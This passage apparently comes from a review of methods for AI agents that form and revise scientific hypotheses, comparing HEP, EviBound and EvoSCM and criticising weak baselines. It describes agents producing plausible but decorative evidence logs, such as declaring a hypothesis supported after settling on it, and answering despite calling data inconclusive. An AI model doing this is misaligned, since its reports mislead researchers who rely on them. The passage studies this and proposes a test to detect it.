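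The quality of the comparisons varies. Zhao and colleagues gave four rival methods the same model and experimental budget, and Choudhury and colleagues included a strong earlier method for choosing questions. The comparisons for HEP and EviBound are much weaker. An obvious baseline for HEP would be a short prompt telling the agent to list rival explanations, state what each predicts and update its probabilities after every result. Simple prompts such as "Think in Opposites" and "Dual Goal" improved reasoning models' success in the number game, so a more elaborate system should be shown to outperform a simple prompt.

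### Whether the record affects the conclusion

A language model can easily write a plausible record of hypotheses, evidence and changing probabilities. Under HEP, an agent that has already settled on an answer could attach a favourable result, state a probability of 81% and declare the hypothesis supported without breaking any rules. Even an accurate record may not affect the conclusion, as when agents in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* called their data inconclusive and answered anyway.

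Researchers can test whether an agent uses its log by reversing one logged result halfway through an investigation, letting the agent continue, and checking whether its final report changes. If the report doesn't change, the agent isn't using the log. Tsvilodub and colleagues did something similar when they altered a model's internal beliefs and measured the effect on its recommendations.

In EvoSCM, an open-weight model, Qwen3.6, scored 31% for explaining the invented worlds on its own, 49% with causal models it had developed itself, and 74% with causal models from GPT-5.6 Sol. Its answers depended on the causal models it received. The 74% score doesn't show that Qwen had become better at revising hypotheses, since GPT-5.6 Sol had already done the revising.
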